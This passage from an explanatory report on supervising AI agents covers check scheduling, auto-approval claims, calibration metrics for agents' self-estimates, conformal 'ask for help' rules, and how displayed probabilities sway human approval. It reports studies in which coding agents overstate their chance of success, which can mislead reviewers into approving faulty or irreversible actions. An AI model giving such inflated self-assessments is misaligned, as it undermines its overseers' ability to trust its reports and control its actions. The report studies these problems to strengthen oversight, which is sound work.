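*y* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75) = 2.36 + 0.2*y*, so *y* = 2.95

Checking only at the end is faster. If redoing a step takes 5 units, the same calculation gives:

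*B*(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 5 + *B*(1)), so *B*(1) = 2.75

*x* = 1 + 0.8 × 2.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 5 + *x*), so *x* = 5.5

*y* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 10 + *y*) + 0.16 × (2 + 5 + 2.75), so *y* = 5.95

| Time to redo one step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.95 |

Checking after each step becomes faster once redoing a step takes more than 3.2 units. The formula slightly overstates the time frequent checks take, because it includes an inspection even when only one step has run since the last check and the reviewer already knows where the error is.

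### How far apart to put the checks

For a long task of similar steps, the same reasoning gives a rough rule. Suppose the reviewer checks every *n* steps and each step fails with a small probability *q*. Confirmation then costs *c*/*n* per step. About *nq* of the stretches between checks contain an error, and on average she inspects half of such a stretch and the agent repeats half of it. If inspecting one step takes *d* and redoing it takes *r*, errors cost about *qn*(*d* + *r*)/2 per step. The total is smallest when

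*n* = √(2*c* / (*q*(*d* + *r*)))

In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues assumed an image-editing task where each step succeeds 91 percent of the time, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing it takes 10 seconds. The rule then puts a check about every four steps, or every twelve if steps succeed 99 percent of the time. Their full calculation shows a similar pattern on a 16-step task, with a check after nearly every step when the success rate is 70 percent or less and a single check at the end when it is 99 percent.

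Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors still needs checks half as often. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact rule of this type from the mathematics that engineers use to decide how often a long computation should save its state. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, their forecasts identified the most efficient interval for every amount of verification effort they tried. However, a program did the checking, and unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get tired or take breaks.

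Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that place checks at random, with 5,000 runs for each. Schedules with very few checks lost time to repeated work, and those with very many lost time to confirmation. Their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. For tasks with similar steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement. The simulations share the model's assumptions, so they cannot show whether those assumptions hold for real reviewers.

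### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted errors they had seen real agents make, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. Participants marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there. Each person also had one trial without an error, so they would not expect one every time.

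| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |
| All tasks | | | 13.54% |

Intermediate checks reduced the average task time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38 percent less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They spent 17 percent less time on diagnosis, and the agent spent 22 percent less time redoing steps. The checks shortened the task by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

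Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a check at the end and two had no preference. Seventy-one percent agreed that the extra checks saved time, but such impressions are weak evidence that they did. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19 percent longer.

The experiment compared only these two arrangements. It did not test checking every step, checking once halfway through or interrupting the agent at will, so a single check halfway through might have saved as much time. The experiment supports checking before the end, but not the model's choice of checkpoints.

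Every trial in the comparison also contained an error. At the success probabilities in the table, about a third of runs in each task would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use could therefore be smaller than 13.54 percent. However, first errors come early somewhat more often than late, and intermediate checks help most with early errors.

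### Reviewers who are absent or miss the error

Participants sat in front of the agent until it finished. The intermediate checks saved them about 36 seconds per task, less than half the median wait that Zhu and colleagues recorded for a developer's next message. If the agent makes one extra stop while the reviewer is away from her desk, the wait can be longer than the time the whole schedule of checks saves.

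The calculation also changes if the reviewer does other work while the agent runs. In the model, the agent's repeated steps count as her time. If she does the payroll while the agent copies the records again, the repeat takes little of her attention, but each check interrupts her. Saving her attention then requires fewer checks than finishing early does, and a company has to decide which it wants.

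The model also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error, but real reviewers often don't. Even in the small study behind it, participants in three of the cooking trials saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake. In this scheme, a missed error does more damage than a late check. Once the manager confirms step two, the model treats that step as correct from then on. If she missed an error there and discovers after step four that the phone numbers are missing, she starts her search at step three, after the step that contains the mistake.

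The schedule also depends on the success probability of each step, and a wrong estimate puts the checks in the wrong places. People's own sense of difficulty may not be a better guide. Participants saw shopping as trivial and expected fewer checks there, although agents often failed at it.

Time is also the wrong measure for an action that nobody can undo. The formula assumes that the agent can repeat any faulty step and that the check comes after the step. A check after the old database has been deleted would be useless. Zhou and colleagues propose that future work explore compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

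Developers seem to want stops of this kind. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Some people are willing to spend much more time on checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 22.4 percent of its survey respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

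### Does automated approval increase output?

Zhou and colleagues saved time by adding checks, while Anthropic reports a gain from removing them. Among business customers who adopted its automated reviewer, called auto mode, users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues started from a single check at the end, while auto mode replaces approval requests before many individual commands.

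But the 25 percent figure does not show that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic does not explain how it made the comparison. If it compared people who use auto mode with people who don't, the users may already have been more productive. Developers who submit many changes see the most approval requests and have the most reason to switch them off. They may also have better automated tests, which make it safer to let an agent work without approval. If Anthropic instead compared the same people before and after they switched, newer models or the users' growing experience could explain some of the increase.

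The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of work, because it rises when a developer splits one change into three or when a faulty change leads to another request that repairs it.

Other company figures measure interruptions, not hours. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also found that sandboxing, which lets an agent work freely within a restricted area, cut permission requests by 84 percent inside the company. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often. How much time this saves depends on how long each stop delayed the work. An agent that used to stop every two minutes would run for 18 minutes with Anthropic's ninefold increase. That may save only a few clicks for a developer who was watching anyway, but it could save most of an hour for one who was in a meeting.

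Anthropic could have tested the claim more convincingly when it changed the default. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Team plan started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on themselves. Comparing how output changed on the two plans over those weeks, counting everyone whether or not they used auto mode, would have removed much of the self-selection. Random assignment would be better still, because the plans serve different companies. Either test should also count defects and withdrawn changes, because saving time on approvals helps little if developers spend that time on repairs.

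## Testing the system's feasibility estimates before anyone relies on them

To decide whether to approve the migration and how often to check, the manager needs an estimate of how likely the agent's steps are to succeed. She will usually get that estimate from the agent. Before she uses it, she needs to know how the agent arrived at it and how well its earlier estimates matched what happened.

### Three ways to produce an estimate

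A program can prove that a plan works within a formal model of the world, which lists what each step requires and what it changes. For the migration, the model might specify that copying requires matching tables and that deletion requires a completed comparison. The program goes through the six steps in order and either confirms that the plan reaches its goal or finds the first step that cannot run. The result is certain within the model, even for a plan nobody has tried, but it covers only what somebody wrote into the model. If copying always transfers every record in the model, the program will approve a plan even though the real connection may drop after 3,870 of the 4,000 records.

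Simulators have the same weakness. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that simulating a plan's physical outcome guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes.

A second kind of estimate is a probability learned from past outcomes. If the agent has carried out 200 similar migrations and 160 of them worked, 80 percent is a reasonable estimate for the next one. A statistical model can refine it with details such as the size of the database. This kind of estimate accounts for failures that nobody thought to model, such as dropped connections. But it requires reliable records of enough attempts, and it can be badly wrong when the next job is unlike the earlier ones.

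The developer can also ask the language model for a number. This works for any plan and takes very little computation, and the number is probably what the manager will see in her approval box. But the model generates "90 percent" in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in the method connects the number to outcomes. It deserves trust only if a comparison with outcomes supports it.

### A test on ten plans

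To make that comparison, the company writes down each estimate before anyone knows the outcome. Somebody other than the agent then records whether the plan worked, using a definition of success agreed beforehand. Every plan in the test has to run, including those the manager would have rejected, because if she runs only the plans with high estimates, she can't find out whether the low ones were right. She can run them all safely on a test copy of the database.

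Suppose the agent rates ten plans, with these results:

| Estimate | Plans | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The mean gap is the average estimate minus the overall success rate. Here the average estimate is 55 percent and half the plans succeeded, so the gap is 5 percentage points. The gap is small only because the high estimates were too high and the low ones too low, so the errors nearly cancel.

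Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation. It groups estimates of similar value, takes the absolute difference between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of plans in each group. The two groups are off by 0.30 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. Researchers often use ten groups, which requires many more than ten plans.

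The Brier score is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. A plan rated at 90 percent adds 0.01 to the total if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A plan rated at 20 percent adds 0.64 if it succeeds and 0.04 if it fails. The total for the ten plans is 3.05, so the score is 0.305.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The five successes and five failures form 25 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher estimate in nine of them, the failure does in four, and 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

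Testers can compare the agent's estimates with two alternatives. The first assigns every plan the base rate of 50 percent. The second uses the agent's record to correct its estimates, replacing 90 percent with 60 percent and 20 percent with 40 percent.

| | Mean gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimates | +5 points | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
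| Corrected estimates | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The constant forecast of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated and beats the agent on three of the four measures, but it can't help the manager choose which plans to review. If she has time to read only five closely, she can use the agent's estimates to pick the five rated at 20 percent. She would find three of the five failures among them, against an average of 2.5 if she picked at random. The correction doesn't change which plans she would read, because it keeps them in the same order.

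Calibration matters more when the reviewer has to weigh a risk against a cost. If a failed plan costs $1,000, a 90 percent chance of success implies an expected loss of $100. But the plans the agent rated at 90 percent succeeded 60 percent of the time, so the expected loss was $400. A company should therefore report a measure of each property, not only the one that makes its agent look better.

### What happened when coding agents estimated their own success

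*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of this kind on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems with automated tests of the solutions. The average solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, then estimated the probability of success. It could read the code but not run or change it.

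After execution, when the second agent could see the finished solution, its estimates of the chance of success averaged 73 percent for GPT, 77 percent for Gemini and 61 percent for Claude. The true success rates were 35, 22 and 27 percent, respectively.

The table compares three sets of estimates for each model. The "base rate" rows show the score a forecaster would get by giving the model's true success rate every time, and are not from the study.

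| Model | Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Before execution | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After execution | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| | Base rate, 35% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | Before execution | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After execution | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After looking for bugs | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| | Base rate, 22% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
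| Claude | Before execution | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After execution | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After looking for bugs | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| | Base rate, 27% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast has a better Brier score than every set of estimates in the table. Most of the errors were also overestimates, which are the dangerous kind at an approval gate. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30 percent. A reviewer who read only the work with low estimates would have missed most of the failures.

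#### Before and during the work

The estimates made before execution are the closest to what the manager sees when she approves a plan. For these, the second agent had only the task description and the existing code. Its estimates averaged about 70 percent for GPT and 64 percent for Claude. Gemini's averaged 99 percent, so they barely distinguished one task from another.

AUROC was slightly higher before execution than after it for all three models, even though the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. When asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, for example, the agent first estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to know. After seeing a neat solution, it raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the solution failed.

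The measurements are too imprecise to establish this pattern. For GPT, the 95 percent interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before execution and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The intervals overlap heavily and all four include 0.50, so even the estimates with higher AUROC may have been no better than guesses for ranking tasks.

The researchers also asked for estimates when the working agent had completed 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps. GPT's average fell from 67 to 47 percent, Gemini's from 87 to 67 and Claude's from 58 to 17, which is below Claude's true success rate. Claude's falling confidence would be a poor reason to call the manager, because it wasn't concentrated in runs that were about to fail. Its estimate fell in 97 percent of runs, and by more in the successful ones (46 points) than in the failed ones (38 points). Gemini was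 a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the 25 percent point to 0.64 at the other two.

#### Asking the agent to look for bugs

In another version, the second agent had instructions to search for problems in the finished solution before giving an estimate. This narrowed the gap between the average estimate and the true success rate from 39 to 26 points for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. It also raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

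The bug-finding prompt can help, as it did with a one-line repair to a library catalog that turned out to fail. With the ordinary prompt, the agent estimated an 85 percent chance that the repair would work. With the bug-finding prompt, it found another part of the program that would still leave out the new field, and the estimate dropped to 25 percent.

A prompt like this could improve the agent's judgment or just lower every estimate. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the estimates fell for working and failed solutions. GPT's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points for working solutions and 12 for failed ones. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Gemini and Claude may have become better at recognizing failures, but there were so few successes that the differences could also be due to chance.

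#### Correcting the numbers afterward

A uniform error is easy to correct without another prompt. Platt scaling, a standard statistical method, converts an original estimate *s* into a new one with an S-shaped curve:

new estimate = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*))

Choosing the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the recorded outcomes cut GPT's ECE after execution from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues give this result only for GPT.

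The correction fixed the estimates' calibration but did not improve their discrimination. As long as *a* is positive, the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Because GPT's original estimates barely separated success from failure, the corrected ones must mostly lie close to 35 percent, and the manager would see a calibrated estimate that is almost the same for every plan.

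A second opinion from a rival company's model would not have removed the upward bias in the estimates. Before execution, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks and were right on 38 percent of those. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. The estimates were too high for every combination of rater and solver.

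#### How far the results apply

Newer models have replaced all three of these and presumably solve more of the tasks, which alone could shrink the gap. An agent that always estimates a 70 percent chance of success is badly overconfident if it succeeds 30 percent of the time, but underconfident if it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The study also covered only software with automated tests, and Gemini solved just 22 of the 100 tasks. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would do on a database migration. The company has to repeat the test with its own agent and kind of work. Testing 100 plans will give it intervals about as wide as these, and halving their width would take about 400 plans.

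### Evidence from other models and longer tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found similar overconfidence on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate beforehand, though most could rank the tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success, except among the Claude models.

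The researchers also tested whether overconfidence affects what a model does. Each model could accept or decline nine work contracts, offered one at a time. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost nothing. All the models decided fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Overconfidence could also make an agent ask for help too rarely when its instructions are to ask the manager whenever it is unsure.

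In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked agents for an estimate after every tool call in longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus lost confidence. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent watching the work. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether the choice of agent explains the different results. A developer should not assume that a rise or fall in confidence means the same thing in two systems.

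In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, so a company should evaluate early and late estimates separately.

Lin and colleagues also show that good estimates for single steps do not guarantee a good estimate for the whole task, because failures at different steps may be linked. A manager who wants to rely on whole-plan estimates therefore has to test them against the outcomes of whole plans.

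### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Developers can also try to improve the estimates in training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that acted in simulated environments and stated at every step how likely it was to finish the task. The main reward for an estimate *c* was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt finally succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and it pays the agent to be honest. If the true chance is 20 percent, stating 20 percent earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90 percent earns only 0.35.

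In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The share of tasks completed stayed at about 20 percent.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Failed attempts ran for many more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. Predicting a 5.7 percent chance of success at every step would have scored 0.054, as good as the worst of the trained versions and not far behind the best.

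AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something more. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognizing which tasks are too hard, and recognizing which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong. The gain in ALFWorld was in the first ability. Training did not reliably improve the second, although there was some improvement early in the attempts in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Estimates like these could help the manager decide which jobs need her attention, but not which of two plans for the same migration is better.

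An agent's estimates can appear to predict success when they mainly reflect how long it has been working. In an earlier stage of the research, which used recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Comparing estimates from the same point in each task avoids this problem.

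The evidence is still limited because the model is small and old by current standards, each version of the live training ran only once, and the results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive.

### Using the record of the whole run

Another approach estimates the chance of success from how the agent produced its answer, without changing the agent. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from these probabilities over an entire run, such as how much they varied within a step and how they changed between steps. A simple statistical model then learned from the outcomes of past runs which features went with success.

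The table compares the confidence that agents stated with the better of two versions of this method.

| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very difficult expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

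Unlike Platt scaling, the method can change the order of the estimates because it brings in new information, and it noticeably improved discrimination on the first two tests. On HLE, ECE improved greatly but AUROC barely moved, so most of the gain was in calibration.

The method did poorly on tasks unlike those it had learned from. After learning from SimpleQA, it had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA, three times as high as when it learned from GPQA itself. After learning from a set of multiple-choice questions, it had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. A version that learned from seven different sets did better on GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, with an ECE of 0.118 and an AUROC of 0.647. A version that learned from GAIA directly had a worse ECE (0.142) but a better AUROC (0.686).

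Most of these tests score answers to questions, a task quite different from changing a live database. The method also needs a finished run and token probabilities, which only some models provide. It could help the manager judge the copied records before the deletion, but it cannot help her decide whether to approve the plan at the start.

### How robots used estimates to choose an action

Robotics researchers were among the first to combine language models with estimates learned from outcomes. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that controlled a robot in an office kitchen. A language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. A second model, trained on successful and failed attempts, estimated how likely the robot was to complete each skill in its current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers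 and carried out the skill with the highest product.

Suppose someone asks a robot for a sponge that is not in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. If the robot's chances of completing them are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge.

SayCan chose a correct plan for 84 percent of 101 instructions, compared with 67 percent when the researchers removed the learned success estimates. The robot completed 74 percent of the tasks. But SayCan only ranked the options, so the robot carried out the highest-scoring one even if every score was low. It had no rule for asking a person.

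### Conformal prediction: when the robot should ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system with a rule for when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model lists several possible next actions and assigns each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to give a guarantee about new ones.

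The same rule could work for an office agent. Suppose the manager has given it nine instructions and afterward confirmed what she meant by each. The model had assigned these probabilities to the action she meant:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

1. Subtract each probability from 1 to get an error score. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
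2. Choose how often the kept actions must include the right one, say 80 percent of the time.
3. Multiply 80 percent by the number of cases plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth score, which is 0.70.
4. Keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

The manager now tells the agent to "clear out the inactive customers". The model gives "move them to an archive" a probability of 0.55, "delete them" 0.35 and "export them to a spreadsheet" 0.10. Two actions pass the threshold, so the agent asks the manager which one to take. If the probabilities had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it would have archived the customers without asking.

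The 80 percent figure assumes that the new instruction comes from the same source as the other nine. Its error score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest of the old scores, so the right action passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Poor probabilities lower the threshold, so more actions pass it and the agent asks more often.

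#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over many sets of past cases and many new instructions, so it does not give the manager an 80 percent chance on the particular instruction in front of her. All the errors could fall on deletion requests if those requests are rare enough. A company that wanted a guarantee for deletions would have to collect a separate record of deletion requests and set a separate threshold for them.

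With only nine past cases, the threshold also depends heavily on which nine were used. Ren and colleagues used 400 and adjusted the calculation so that the guarantee would hold for at least 99 percent of the sets they could have drawn. Labeling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks. KnowNo scores each past multi-step task by the lowest confidence assigned to a correct choice at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

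The guarantee also depends on three assumptions. New instructions must come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption that fails if the company starts a new kind of project. The person must answer correctly when the robot asks, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, KnowNo chose the right plan 87 percent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

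KnowNo met its planning guarantee by asking for help often. In the kitchen test, it asked in 67 percent of the trials. A simpler method, which added up the model's probabilities until they passed a fixed total, chose the right plan equally often but asked in 81 percent. In another test, where a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75 percent, KnowNo asked at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials. So many requests may be acceptable for a robot that would otherwise get most of its plans wrong, but in an office they could make people less attentive, and the guarantee depends on their attention.

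#### Asking less often

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses conformal prediction while training the language model, so that the model learns to leave fewer actions above the threshold. It reports significantly fewer requests for help than earlier methods. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) changes how the robot estimates probabilities. The model first lists what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, then judges which actions would suit each one. For the inactive customers, it would consider whether the manager wants a shorter list or wants the data permanently deleted. With this method, the robot asked less often, and the actions it kept still usually included the right one.

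*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests thresholds on complete runs, including the robot's movements, and counts whether each run succeeded rather than judging each choice separately. A doubtful choice early in a run can change everything that follows, and a threshold based on separate choices would not account for this.

All three papers concern robots. For the company's migration, the equivalent would be full rehearsals on copies of the database, with the manager answering the agent's questions as she would on a working day. Her mistakes would then count in the success rate, whereas KnowNo assumes the person answering makes none.

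## How displayed probabilities change what people approve

Even an accurate estimate helps only if the manager acts on it sensibly. Whether she should approve the plan also depends on what she would gain if it works and lose if it fails.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a successful plan gains *G*, a failed one loses *L*, and rejecting the plan costs nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, approving the plan gains on average

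*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G*), so she should approve only when the chance of success is higher than that.

Suppose the agent offers to merge duplicate customer records. If the merge works, the manager saves one hour. If it fails, she spends two hours on repairs. Approving therefore saves time on average only if the chance of success is above 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 percent. The approval box shows 77 percent, so she approves and expects to gain 0.31 hours (0.77 × 1 − 0.23 × 2). If the true chance is 22 percent, approving loses 1.34 hours on average (0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 2). The gap between 77 and 22 percent is realistic, because Kaddour and colleagues measured it for Gemini after execution.

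A wrong probability does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true one. If the true chance were 70 percent, she would still be right to approve. The threshold also rises steeply with the stakes. If deleting the old database saves an hour of upkeep and losing the records would create 200 hours of work, the agent needs a 99.5 percent chance of success. Nobody should approve that deletion at a displayed 77 percent, but a displayed 99.5 percent would be very hard to verify, because an agent with that success rate fails about once in 200 attempts, compared with about twice at 99 percent.

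The manager can also check the plan before she decides. If a check takes six minutes and always reveals a bad plan, it beats approving the merge unread when the chance of success is below 95 percent, and beats rejecting it unread when the chance is above 10 percent. Both 77 and 22 percent lie in that range, so she should check in either case, and the error in the estimate hardly matters. If the check catches only half of the bad plans, she still loses 0.66 hours on average when the true chance is 22 percent, so rejecting the plan outright would be better. The displayed probability therefore matters most when the reviewer cannot check the plan well.

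*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI but may misjudge how often it succeeds. A worker who believes the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 65 percent, may rely on it too much. One who underestimates the AI does more of the work by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also gives up useful help.

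### People respond to the number, but may not decide better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each of 40 predictions, participants could keep their own answer or use an AI's. Half of the participants saw how often the AI was right about similar people, shown as "correct N times out of 10". Half of all participants also saw the AI's answer, while the others had to decide whether to use it without seeing it.

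Participants who saw no confidence score used the AI's answers about equally often regardless of its confidence. Those who were shown a score used the answers more often when the score was above 80 percent. They did so even when they couldn't see the AI's answer, the condition closest to plan approval.

Their final answers were no more accurate, though. Participants working alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. A low score gave participants a reason to use their own judgment, but their judgment was weakest in those cases. When the score was high, they seldom disagreed with the AI anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better calibrated trust would help more if people knew things the AI did not. They gave half of the participants a fact about each person that the AI lacked. This had no clear benefit,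 but the AI was almost as accurate without that fact as with it.

A reviewer at an approval gate can improve on the AI just by rejecting a bad plan, whereas these participants had to come up with a better answer. Rejecting the merge that has a 22 percent chance saves 1.34 hours on average, even if the reviewer cannot write a better plan. An accurate estimate could therefore improve the reviewer's decisions even though it did not improve the participants'.

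An inaccurate displayed probability can make decisions worse, even among experts. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians used an AI to diagnose breast ultrasound images. High confidence scores increased their trust but also led to over-reliance and reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them more cautious and slower. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that when an AI's confidence scores were too low, people ignored useful advice and their accuracy improved less.

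### Does correcting the number change what people do?

One remedy is to calibrate the estimates before displaying them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments that tested this. In the first, 150 people saw a chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the chance of repayment. Each participant judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the system.

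Calibration alone changed neither the trust ratings nor the correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's actions. But the original probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. Calibration reduced their ECE from 0.09 to 0.01 for rain and from 0.06 to 0.01 for loans, while the coding agents' estimates had an ECE between 0.24 and 0.77. Correlation is also a poor measure here because a uniform shift in the probabilities doesn't affect it. If a system lowered every probability by 20 points and people approved far fewer loans as a result, the correlation could stay the same. The experiments therefore don't show whether lowering a displayed probability from 77 to 22 percent would stop people from approving.

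Nizri and colleagues also tried to correct for how people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk from behavioral economics, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

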